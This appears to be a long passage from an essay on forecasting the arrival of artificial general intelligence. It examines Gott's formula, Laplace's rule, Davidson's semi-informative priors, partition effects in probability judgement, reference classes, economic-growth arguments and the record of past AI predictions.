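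A forecaster who doesn't assume any typical scale for the problem can derive the formula except for its exponent. The chance of failing all the way from $C_1$ to $C_2$ can then depend only on their ratio. A fourfold increase in effort is two doublings, so the chance of failing throughout it must be the square of the chance for one doubling. This gives $(C_1/C_2)^a$, where $a$ is a positive number that the lack of a typical scale doesn't determine. If the effort grows from 70 to 80 years, the chance of success in those ten years is 6.5% when $a$ is a half, 12.5% when it is 1 and 23% when it is 2. Gott's assumption about a random point amounts to choosing $a = 1$.

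In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves showed that using Gott's formula for prediction means assuming a prior density proportional to $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the total duration. This prior has no built-in time scale, but its total is infinite because the density grows without limit at very short durations. Setting a minimum duration fixes this and gives a Pareto distribution. But a minimum of one year brings back Laplace's problem, because the chance of AGI within the first ten years of effort would have been 90%.

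In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves objected that most things have a time scale. A person has a typical lifespan, and a kitchen timer set for 30 minutes will ring 30 minutes after it starts, however long it has already been ticking. Even Stonehenge has a time scale, set by the rate of erosion. He concluded that people have to judge case by case whether the formula applies. Someone who thinks AGI needs four more ideas at about four years each has a time scale in mind and shouldn't use the formula. It suits only people who think they know of no such time scale.

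Suppose they do think so. With 70 years of effort behind them, the formula gives AGI in the next ten years a chance of $1 - 70/80$, or 12.5%. (An even spread over the next 80 years gives the same figure, but that is a coincidence.)

Suppose they measure effort in researcher-years instead. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036. If it has always grown at that rate and continues to, the cumulative total of researcher-years will grow to about 2.8 times its current size in the next ten years. The formula then gives AGI a chance of about $1 - 1/2.8$, or 65%, in that time.

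| What counts as a unit of effort | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 12.5% |
| A researcher-year | 65% |
| A doubling of the number of researchers | 12.5% |

The last row follows because steady growth produces doublings at regular intervals. At 11% a year, there have been about 10.5 doublings since 1956, and the next decade will add 1.5. Davidson similarly defines his trials as percentage increases because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

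Most of the 65% doesn't depend on the number of researchers continuing to grow. At 11% growth a year, about two-thirds of all researcher-years so far fall in the last ten years. If growth stopped today, the next decade would still nearly double the total, and the chance would be about 50%. Davidson found a similar jump when he applied Laplace's rule to 2020 to 2036, from 20% with calendar years to 71% with researcher-years. He didn't trust either figure, because the rule gives chances that are too high early on.

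Choosing between counting calendar years and counting researcher-years means taking a view about how research works. If the number of AI researchers has grown 11% a year since 1956, there are now about 1,500 times as many. A forecaster who counts calendar years assumes that a year of work by all of them is no more likely to produce AGI than a year of work by the few in 1956. That could be roughly true if each discovery has to wait for the one before it. A forecaster who counts researcher-years assumes that 1,500 people working for one year are as likely to succeed as one person working for 1,500 years. This ignores duplicated work and the chance that the easy discoveries came first. If computing power is the bottleneck, both forecasters are counting the wrong thing.

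*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts Davidson's central estimates between the 2030s and mid-century, depending mainly on how a trial is defined and how fast research inputs grow. This makes his forecasts sound earlier than they are, since his central case gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2100. But the review is right that his forecasts depend heavily on these two choices.

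The record gives some help in choosing between clocks. In 2016, someone counting calendar years would have put the chance of no AGI by 2026 at 60/70, or 86%, while someone counting researcher-years would have put it at 35%. Assuming AGI has not arrived, that decade favours calendar years by a factor of about 2.4. A forecaster who had trusted the two clocks equally would now give 71% to calendar years and 29% to researcher-years, and her chance of AGI in the next ten years would be 28%. If she starts the comparison in 2006, the factor is 5.8 and the chance falls to 20%. The failure to reach AGI so far is therefore evidence against counting researcher-years, but how strong it is depends on when she thinks success first became a serious possibility.

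### How people's estimates follow the list

People also show partition dependence without adopting any explicit rule. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked two groups of students about the following week's weather. One group estimated the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day, a wording that suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. The other group estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which brings all seven days to mind. The first group's median answer was 30% and the second's was 15%, although both were judging the same event.

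These experiments were small, with 94 people in the one that included the Sunday question. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of them with 603 Americans. The seven-day wording lowered the median for Sunday from about 24% to about 15%. Another question asked whether the warmest day would be a weekday, where thinking of seven days should raise the estimate to about 5/7, and the median rose from 60% to 71%. So the seven-day wording doesn't simply push people towards low numbers.

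Most of the effects in the replication were weaker than in the original study, and some were absent. The wording made no clear difference to estimates of the chance that IBM's share price would rise the most among the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. It also didn't change how many people chose a $50 bet on IBM over a guaranteed $10. In the original study, 23% took a bet of this kind with the two-way wording and 11% with the other wording.

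Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, ran five studies and proposed that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little. In one study, described in Fox, Bardolet and Lieb's chapter in *Experimental Business Research Volume III* (2005), members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgement professionally, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw "more than 1,000" as one of five ranges, and their median probability for it was 12%. The others saw it split into four of the five ranges, and their probabilities for those four added up to 27%.

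In the other study, MBA students estimated where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. For the Jakarta index, which they knew almost nothing about, they gave a median probability of 25% to a close at 4,000 or below when that outcome was one of four ranges, and 75% when it was split into three of the four, exactly as equal weighting would give. For the NASDAQ, which they knew fairly well, the medians were 25% and 50%.

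An AGI forecaster is probably somewhere between these two cases. She knows more about AI than the students knew about Jakarta, but she has no record of previous AGIs. If a form lists each decade to 2100 and then "later", she may start near one in nine for each option. If the form asks only whether AGI will come before 2036, she may start near one half. AI researchers' survey answers also shift with the wording of the question.

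Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't reliably prevent this. In the experiments in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's lower and upper probabilities also shifted with the partition. However, the statistician Peter Walley has a model of such ranges that avoids the problem.

### What defences of the principle can fix

Some philosophers and physicists think the cube factory doesn't refute the principle of indifference. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that the right division often follows from what a question leaves out. His main example was a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Different ways of choosing a random chord give 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. As *What makes a probability question well defined part ii* explains, Bertrand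 didn't specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer must be the same for every size and position. This requirement leads to 1/2.

If the answer for the cubes shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, the natural choice under Jaynes's approach is equal weight per factor of ten, as in Dan's forecast. Suppose the smallest cube has a side of 0.1 cm. The chance of a side of at most 1 cm is then 77%, whether one works with length, area or volume, because squaring or cubing stretches every factor of ten equally. But someone still has to choose the size of the smallest cube.

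The approach helps less for AGI, because years and researcher-years aren't related in that way. If the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage each year, every factor of ten in researcher-years takes the same number of calendar years. Giving equal weight to each factor of ten in researcher-years therefore gives equal weight to each calendar year, so Dan's method, applied to researcher-years, produces Carla's forecast. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, doubts that Jaynes resolved even Bertrand's puzzle, which is much better defined than the AGI problem.

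Another defence of equal weighting uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, which is largest when they are all equal. Choosing the distribution with the most entropy therefore gives equal weight to each possibility on a list, so by itself this method still depends on how the possibilities are listed. More information can improve the method. If a forecaster knows the average waiting time, the distribution with the most entropy over calendar time declines exponentially, and she doesn't have to choose a final year. An average of 100 years gives the next ten years a probability of 9.5%, and an average of 1,000 years gives them 1%. But people disagree about the average waiting time for AGI.

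The philosopher Roger White defends the principle by denying that it applies in these puzzles. His argument carries over to AGI with the following possibilities:

- *Soon*: AGI arrives 1 to 10 years from now.
- *Next*: AGI arrives 10 to 19 years from now.
- *Century*: AGI arrives 10 to 100 years from now.

Carla thinks the evidence favours neither *Soon* nor *Next*, and Dan thinks it favours neither *Soon* nor *Century*. If both are right, and such ties carry over from one pair to another, the evidence favours neither *Next* nor *Century*. But *Century* includes *Next* and 81 further years, so anyone should find it more likely. White concludes that at least one of the ties is false. Rejecting a tie would remove the contradiction, but it doesn't show whether Carla or Dan is mistaken.

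Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, objects that White's solution gives up too much, because someone who knows nothing relevant seems to have no reason to lean either way in either comparison. Novack accepts both ties but denies that two options tied with a third must be tied with each other. His analogy is a witness who compares a row of colour swatches with her memory of a getaway car. She can't tell neighbouring swatches apart, so she has no reason to prefer one to the next. But if the row is long enough, the first and last swatches look quite different, and she may have good reason to prefer one of them to the other.

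Novack's principle is about not leaning toward one possibility over another, and it doesn't require equal probabilities, or any probabilities. A forecaster can follow it by not leaning either way between *Soon* and *Next*, or between *Soon* and *Century*. She can't express both attitudes by giving each of the three a single probability, because *Next* and *Century* would then have to be equally likely. Her indifference doesn't support either Carla's 0.9% or Dan's 33%, so she needs another reason to say that AGI within ten years is very unlikely.

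## A prior from seventy years of effort without success

Researchers have tried to build AGI for about seventy years without success. Unlike equal weighting, an argument from this record is based on something that has happened. How low a forecast can it support?

Davidson revised Laplace's rule in a report that Open Philanthropy published in 2021. He imagines a woman who went into isolation in 1956. Every year she learns how much research and computing power went into AI, and whether anyone has built AGI. She also knows that AGI is a central aim of a serious scientific field, and roughly how long other ambitious technologies took, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson calls her forecast a "semi-informative" prior because she knows more than Laplace's rule takes into account.

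### Four inputs

As in Laplace's rule, every trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses four things:

- The start date, after which failures count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The trial, which is a unit of effort such as a calendar year.
- The first-trial probability, $1/N$, which is the chance that the very first trial would have produced AGI. It reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried.
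- The number of virtual successes, $v$, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

Virtual successes are easiest to understand as part of an imaginary record. The forecaster starts as if she had already seen $v$ successes in $vN$ trials, and then adds the real failures to that record. Laplace's rule starts with one success and one failure, so $v = 1$ and $N = 2$. After $n$ real failures,

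$$P(\text{next trial succeeds}) = \frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 if $v$ is 1, but only to 1/110 if $v$ is 10. Davidson keeps $v$ between 0.5 and 1 because values far outside that range give odd results. If $v$ were 0.1, 50 failures would cut the chance from 1/100 to 1/600, although 50 failures are hardly surprising when each trial has a 1% chance. If $v$ were enormous, even 10,000 years of failure would leave the chance almost unchanged.

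When $v$ is 1, multiplying the chances of failure for the next $m$ trials makes most of the terms cancel:

$$P(\text{next } m \text{ trials fail}) = \frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

At the end of 2020, there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. For that period, $N = 2$ gives the same 20% chance of AGI as Laplace's rule. After comparing AGI with past technologies, Davidson preferred an $N$ of about 300, within a range from 100 to 1,000. With $N = 300$, the chance of failure is 363/379, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI.

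By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, and ten years remain. With $N = 300$, the chance of AGI by 2036 is now 2.6%. It has fallen mostly because the period is shorter. At the end of 2020, the chance of AGI within the next ten years was 2.7% with the same $N$, so six more years without AGI have barely changed the ten-year chance.

### What the failures are worth

In the formula for $v = 1$, only the sum of $N$ and $n$ matters, so seventy failures have the same effect as adding 70 to $N$. That changes a forecast a lot if $N$ was 2, but not much if it was 300.

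| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within ten years, seen from 1956 | Same chance, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The long record of failure is strong evidence against the view that AGI would arrive almost at once, but it does little to distinguish between the other views. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave 50% weight to a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 50% to one of 1/1000. Davidson calculates that by 2020 those weights should be 39% and 61%. Sixty-four years of failure therefore give a Bayes factor of about 1.5 in favour of the more pessimistic view.

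Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. A forecaster who goes lower must either think it was reasonable, before research began, to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years, or rely on evidence that Davidson's model leaves out.

We can use a forecaster's current probability to work out what she would have expected in 1956. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the first $N-1$ trials is 50%, so $N$ is roughly the median number of years to AGI that she would have given then. Ben's forecast of 4% within ten years requires an $N$ of 171. In 1956, he would have thought AGI was about 170 years away and given it a 5.6% chance of arriving in the following ten years. A current forecast of 1% requires an $N$ of 921, which implies a forecast of 1.1% in 1956. A forecaster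 who attributes her 1% to seventy years of failure is therefore mistaken, because her forecast would have been almost as low before those failures.

The 1% could still be reasonable, since perhaps people in 1956 should have expected AGI to take nine centuries. But that is a claim about how hard AGI is, and it needs its own defence.

The record also limits forecasts of early AGI. Someone who says 50% needs evidence from outside the model with a Bayes factor of 7 even if she starts from Laplace's 12.3%, and a factor of 37 if she accepts an $N$ of 300.

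Other choices of $v$ and the start date can give the failures more weight. Laplace's rule with half a virtual success gives 6.4% for the next ten years. With one virtual success and a start date of 1800, it gives 4.2%, slightly below Davidson's 5%, although his figure was for 16 years. Davidson argues that a year in 5000 BC shouldn't count as a full trial, even if people have wanted thinking machines since antiquity, because technology hardly advanced in it. He weights early years by measures such as world population or economic growth, and finds that even very early start dates lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to around 5%, and never below 1%.

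### If AGI might be impossible

So far the forecaster has assumed that enough effort will eventually produce AGI. If she gives some probability to AGI being impossible, every failure raises that probability, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible but not if it is possible.

How far her probability that AGI is impossible rises depends on how easy she thought AGI would be if it was possible. Davidson starts with a 20% probability of impossibility. By 2020 this rises to 23% if the first-trial probability was 1/300, but to 67% if it was 1/10. With Laplace's 1/2 it rises to 94%, because AGI, if possible, would have had only a 1 in 65 chance of not arriving by 2020. Davidson finds such large increases implausible and treats them as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

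The same calculation from the end of 2026 gives these figures:

| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible (20% in 1956) | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 1/10 | 69% | 3.5% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 3.9% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.0% |

The chance of AGI within ten years stays just under 5% whatever the first-trial probability is. With a high first-trial probability, the failure to build AGI so far suggests that it is impossible, and with a low one, AGI is probably still far off.

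This is an exception to Davidson's conclusion. Someone who put 20% on AGI being impossible and otherwise expected it within about 35 years would have given it an 18% chance of arriving in the first decade. The failures alone have lowered her forecast to 5% for the next decade. So a forecaster can reach a confident late forecast from the record of failure without having expected AGI to take centuries, but she barely reaches it, and only if she can defend the 20%. With 10% on impossibility, her forecast could be as high as 6.7%. Davidson thinks the initial probability of impossibility should be fairly small, because most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle and humans show that general intelligence can exist.

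A later start date also removes the ceiling. If serious attempts began only in 2000, there have been 26 failures, and a forecaster who started with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible could still give it up to about a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

### Faster clocks

Treating each calendar year as a trial ignores the growth of the field. Davidson accounts for that growth with two other kinds of trial, defined by percentage increases in research effort or in computing power.

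When Davidson measures trials by research effort, going from 100 to 200 total researcher-years counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which allows for diminishing returns. The number of researchers in a scientific field typically grows by about 4% a year, so he counts a 4% increase in total researcher-years as one calendar year and keeps $N$ at 300. At the 11% growth he assumed for AI research, each year contains about two and a half trials. That raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. If the growth continues, the chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026 is 5%.

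For computing power, he looked at the largest amount used to develop any single AI system. An OpenAI study suggested that a 1% increase in research did about as much for image recognition as a 5% increase in computation. He had counted a 4% increase in research as one trial, so he counted a 20% increase in computation as one trial too. He combined this method with others that use the human brain or its evolution to estimate how much computation AGI needs.

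| Kind of trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Overall | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The overall central estimate starts with weights of 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson then shifts weight away from the versions of the model that had given AGI the best chance of arriving by 2020. The low estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignores computing power and puts 20% on AGI being impossible. The high estimate uses 1/100 and puts most of its weight on late start dates. The overall probabilities of AGI by 2100 are 5% in the low estimate, 20% in the central one and 35% in the high one.

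These figures date from 2020, and the largest system Davidson considered was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. For his overall central estimate, he assumed that by 2036 the price of computation would fall a hundredfold and the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, which would require spending to grow by about 40% a year. Spending had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and Davidson called the $1 billion figure conservative.

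Higher spending raises the forecast as of 2020 because it fits more trials into the period. With $N = 300$ and the conversion from research to computation, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if spending reaches $100 million, about 9% if it reaches $1 billion and 13% if it reaches $100 billion.

Faster growth in spending doesn't necessarily raise the forecast as seen from today. If spending had kept to a steady path towards $1 billion, the chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026 would be about 5.5%. But if the largest training run already costs $1 billion, ten years ahead of that path, many of the trials that Davidson expected before 2036 have already failed. If spending then stayed at $1 billion, only cheaper computation would produce new trials, and the chance would be about 2.5%. If spending instead reached $100 billion by 2036, the chance would be about 6%. In this model, money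 already spent without producing AGI slightly lowers the chance, and only further growth in spending raises it.

Another of Davidson's methods gives the opposite result. He assumes that AGI needs at least $10^{21}$ operations, roughly enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and gives an 80% chance that it needs no more than $10^{41}$, an estimate of all the computation in the evolution of the brain. He splits the 80% evenly, so each of the twenty factors of ten in between gets 4%. As AI systems pass through these factors without becoming AGI, each remaining factor becomes more likely to be enough. When GPT-3 appeared, the next factor of ten had a 4.4% chance of being enough, and after six factors the next would have a 5.3% chance.

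Someone who believes in an upper limit of this kind should therefore treat each failure as a sign that AGI is getting closer. Davidson's main model can't represent such a limit, because it always leaves a long tail of very late dates. The method gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 assuming low spending and 29% assuming high spending, more than his other ways of counting computation gave.

### What remains of the 8%

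Davidson expected some readers to say that the AI of 2020 was too far from AGI to reach it within five years. He suggested that they count the years through 2025 as failures in advance, which lowered his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed, so if AGI hasn't arrived, 4.6% is the model's central estimate for the eleven years from 2026 through 2036.

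That makes it a confident late forecast, or nearly one. A forecaster who accepts Davidson's central inputs can say "about 5%" without further evidence. She needs a Bayes factor of 21 to reach 50% and 394 to reach 95%. To go down to 1%, she needs evidence against AGI with a Bayes factor of almost 5. The model therefore supports requiring more evidence for early forecasts, but it doesn't support very low probabilities, and someone who rejects the inputs may start from a much higher or lower figure.

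Davidson also did not intend the estimate as a complete forecast. He noted that expert surveys gave AGI higher probabilities over the coming decades than his model did, and that a colleague's study of how much computation AGI would need gave slightly higher ones. In the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a commenter recalls that this study had a median about 30 years away, that the semi-informative priors gave significantly later dates, and that Davidson's later model of AI takeoff gave significantly earlier ones.

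### Objections

The model treats AGI as most likely to arrive in the first year of research, which is hard to believe. A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the copy of Epoch AI's explainer posted on the forum LessWrong, goes further. He says a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability, and he calls the result "useless".

Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but thinks this matters little after several decades. He tested this by modeling AGI as several independent parts that researchers must all complete. He kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25%, the same as with one part and $N = 300$. The chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, then rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Many parts make early success almost impossible, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. When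 researchers had to complete the parts in sequence, the yearly chances were again within a factor of two of the simple model's.

This works only because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are left, and it might be just one. Davidson shows how much the answer changes if she does know, using an example in which each missing part follows Laplace's rule and remains unfinished after 64 years of work. One missing part gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, two give 4% and three give 0.8%. The three-part result is the same whether there were three parts to begin with or a thousand, of which researchers have finished 997. That follows from assuming the parts are independent, whereas most people would take 997 successes as a sign that the last three were manageable. But anyone with good reason to think that several unrelated problems remain has the kind of outside evidence that could justify a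 forecast far below 5%.

A broader objection is that the model leaves out everything people know about AI. Davidson lists this among its main weaknesses and says that for some people the missing evidence is the most important. In 2020 he thought including it would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because AI was nowhere near human ability at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He was judging the systems of the time, so a forecaster today has to make that judgement again.

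One might also worry that the same method would give a respectable probability to finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different, because people looked for the stone for centuries, hardly anyone is looking now, and there is much better reason to think it impossible than to think AGI is. This is a fair reply, but it means that the result depends much more on the inputs than on the formula.

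The economist Robin Hanson, one of three academics who reviewed the report, complains in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to search for them. That complaint is partly fair here, because the 8% depends on the typical growth of a research field, the exchange rate between research and computation, a forecast of spending and a set of weights that Davidson chose by intuition. But Davidson calls many of these inputs highly subjective and provides an online tool that lets readers substitute their own. Another reviewer, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability.

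The first-trial probability matters most. If each calendar year counts as a trial, raising that probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 makes AGI within the next ten years six times as likely, and the record of failure is only weak evidence about which value is right.

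## Which past cases to compare AGI with

The record of failure can't settle the first-trial probability, so a forecaster has to get it from somewhere else. Davidson got it from other things people have tried to do, such as building new technologies and proving mathematical conjectures. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. They use how often, or how quickly, those cases succeeded as a starting estimate for the new case.

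### One event in many classes

The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any single event belongs to many classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Suppose also that 70% of all women her age do, along with 50% of those who smoke and 85% of those who run marathons. All three frequencies are accurate, but each implies a different chance for her.

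Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For an insurer assessing a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons, this rules out the class of all women of 60. But it doesn't decide between smokers and runners, and the insurer may not know of enough marathon runners who smoke to use both traits. For AGI, the narrowest class is attempts to build AGI, none of which has succeeded. A forecaster therefore has to use a wider class to estimate how long success takes, and there are many ways to widen it.

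Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies doesn't avoid the reference class problem. The problem doesn't arise for someone who may believe anything, but someone whose credences must be based on evidence needs to know which cases count as evidence. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, "4%" is incomplete without a condition such as "if AGI is like an open conjecture in mathematics".

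"Taking the outside view" doesn't settle which past cases to compare AGI with, though people often hope it will. A forecaster who compares AGI with earlier technologies and one who compares it with the appearance of a new intelligent species are both taking the outside view. The phrase originally meant ignoring the details of a project and looking at the statistics of similar ones, called a reference class. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that forecasters now also use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. A reviewer of the post replied that the phrase still marks a real difference between looking for patterns in past cases and reasoning about mechanisms, and that seems right.

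### Technologies, upheavals and conjectures

Davidson used four reference classes and drew a first-trial probability from each. For each probability, the next table shows the chance his model gives of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026, with one calendar year as a trial, a start in 1956 and one virtual success. The last column shows the Bayes factor that would raise this chance to 50%.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance within ten years | Factor to reach 50% |
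|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies: lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.3% | 307 |
| Ambitious technologies: conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% | 37 |
| Ambitious technologies: optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% | 12 |
| Technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | at most 1/100 | at most 5.6% | at least 17 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 4.8% | at least 20 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% | 24 |

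He considers the first class the most relevant. It consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a 57% chance of success within a century. But the list leaves out projects that failed and those, such as fusion power, that are still unfinished. AGI may also be harder than most of the technologies listed. He therefore conservatively estimates a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. The cut from 57% to 25% is a judgement, since nobody has a list of the missing failures.

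The second class is a check on the others. Suppose scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020. If the method gave each a 20% chance of succeeding within a decade, it would predict two transformations per decade, far more than anyone has seen. Davidson expects fewer than half a success per decade from the ten, or less than 5% each, which gives a first-trial probability below 1/100. If he expects fewer than a quarter of a success, the limit falls to 1/300. He puts little weight on these numbers because the list of ten is a guess. The limit also applies only to the average, so it doesn't settle whether AGI is more likely to succeed than the other technologies. One technology could have a 30% chance and the other nine 2% each, and the expected number of successes would still be below one half.

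For the third class, Davidson assumes that two transformative developments have happened so far, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind, so its chance is at most 1 in 130 a year. Without the weighting by progress, the limit would be much lower. If the two developments are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, spreading them evenly over 10,000 years gives a rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, and a chance of AGI within ten years of at most 0.2%. Two events are very few to estimate a rate from, and Davidson allows that there may be no past development as large as AGI.

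The mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable conjectures stayed open, without picking them for difficulty, and found that mathematicians resolved about one in 170 open conjectures each year. That rate gives 4%, which is also Ben's forecast. But Davidson thinks this class is the least informative, because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI.

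Another weakness of that class has since become clear. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The rate at which generations of human mathematicians solved conjectures no longer applies to open ones, because the way people solve them has changed. Anyone who uses a past frequency to predict a new case assumes that no such change will happen.

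Davidson combined the classes informally to reach his range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and his central estimate of 1/300, and he leans towards the higher end. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His range implies a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years, so a forecaster who says 4% or 5% can cite most of these comparisons, while one who says 1% is relying on the bottom of the range.

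A forecaster might prefer a class that his reviewers suggested, ancient and extremely difficult ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. After thousands of years, people have achieved only the last of these six, so the class suggests a tiny probability. But the moon landing came only twelve years after the first satellite. It took millennia or about a decade, depending on whether we count from when people first imagined it or from when they began seriously working on it. The forecaster has to decide when serious work on AGI began before she can use the class.

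### Centuries and growth rates

Karnofsky suspects that people who call early AGI "too wild" to believe have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look very unlikely, whatever the detailed arguments are. For example, a founder who says her company will be the next Google may have a good business plan, but there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none become Google.

One option is to compare this century with other centuries. Karnofsky puts a 15% to 30% chance on this being the most important century. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and each would start with less than a one in ten million chance of being the most important. Karnofsky starts from a much higher chance because he asks when humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. He finds it reasonable to expect this within 100,000 years, or to give it a 10%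 chance within 10,000 years, and either assumption implies a chance of about one in 1,000 per century.

He needs a Bayes factor between about 180 and 430 to get from a prior of one in 1,000 to his own estimate, and a factor of at least 1.8 million to get there from one in ten million. The strength of evidence he needs therefore varies ten-thousandfold, depending only on how the reference class is described.

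This comparison, like the extremity of superintelligence, bears more on whether AGI will transform everything than on whether it comes in 2035 or 2150. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks it will matter about as much as electricity isn't claiming that this is the most important century.

Economic growth is a more serious objection to forecasts that AGI will come soon. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over 200 years, and Karnofsky thinks AI that automated scientific research might raise this to 100% a year or more. If such a change were close, one might expect growth in rich countries to be accelerating, but it isn't. He finds this objection reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

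The record of steady growth covers only 200 years, though. If a forecaster knows nothing else, Gott's formula gives steady growth a 4.8% chance of ending within the next ten years and a 27% chance of ending by 2100. Over thousands of years, growth has mostly accelerated. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report from Karnofsky's own organisation, extrapolated that acceleration and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another of the organisation's reports found that stagnation and explosive growth (defined as more than 30% a year) were both plausible this century.

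The two pictures use the same economic history but start at different dates. Starting in 1800 makes the last two centuries look normal, while starting earlier makes them look like a pause. Both pictures also concern the effects of AGI rather than AGI itself. AI could become able to do nearly every cognitive task some years before economic growth changed much, so steady growth is better evidence against upheaval soon than against AGI soon.

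### What failed forecasts can show

Another approach is to look at earlier AI forecasts. People who distrust short timelines often say that experts have promised AGI for decades and have always been wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked this by reading histories of the field and tracking down the original predictions.

He found that optimism really was high between 1956 and 1973. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, and he expected such machines to design better ones. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

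The most famous quotations are less reliable. Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of problem solving and in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so he may not have meant anything like AGI. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article also had other errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon by itself for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

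A 1972 survey gives a better picture of ordinary opinion at the time. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Of them, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. A majority were too early, but a large minority were not, and most of those who were too early had expected it to take more than 20 years.

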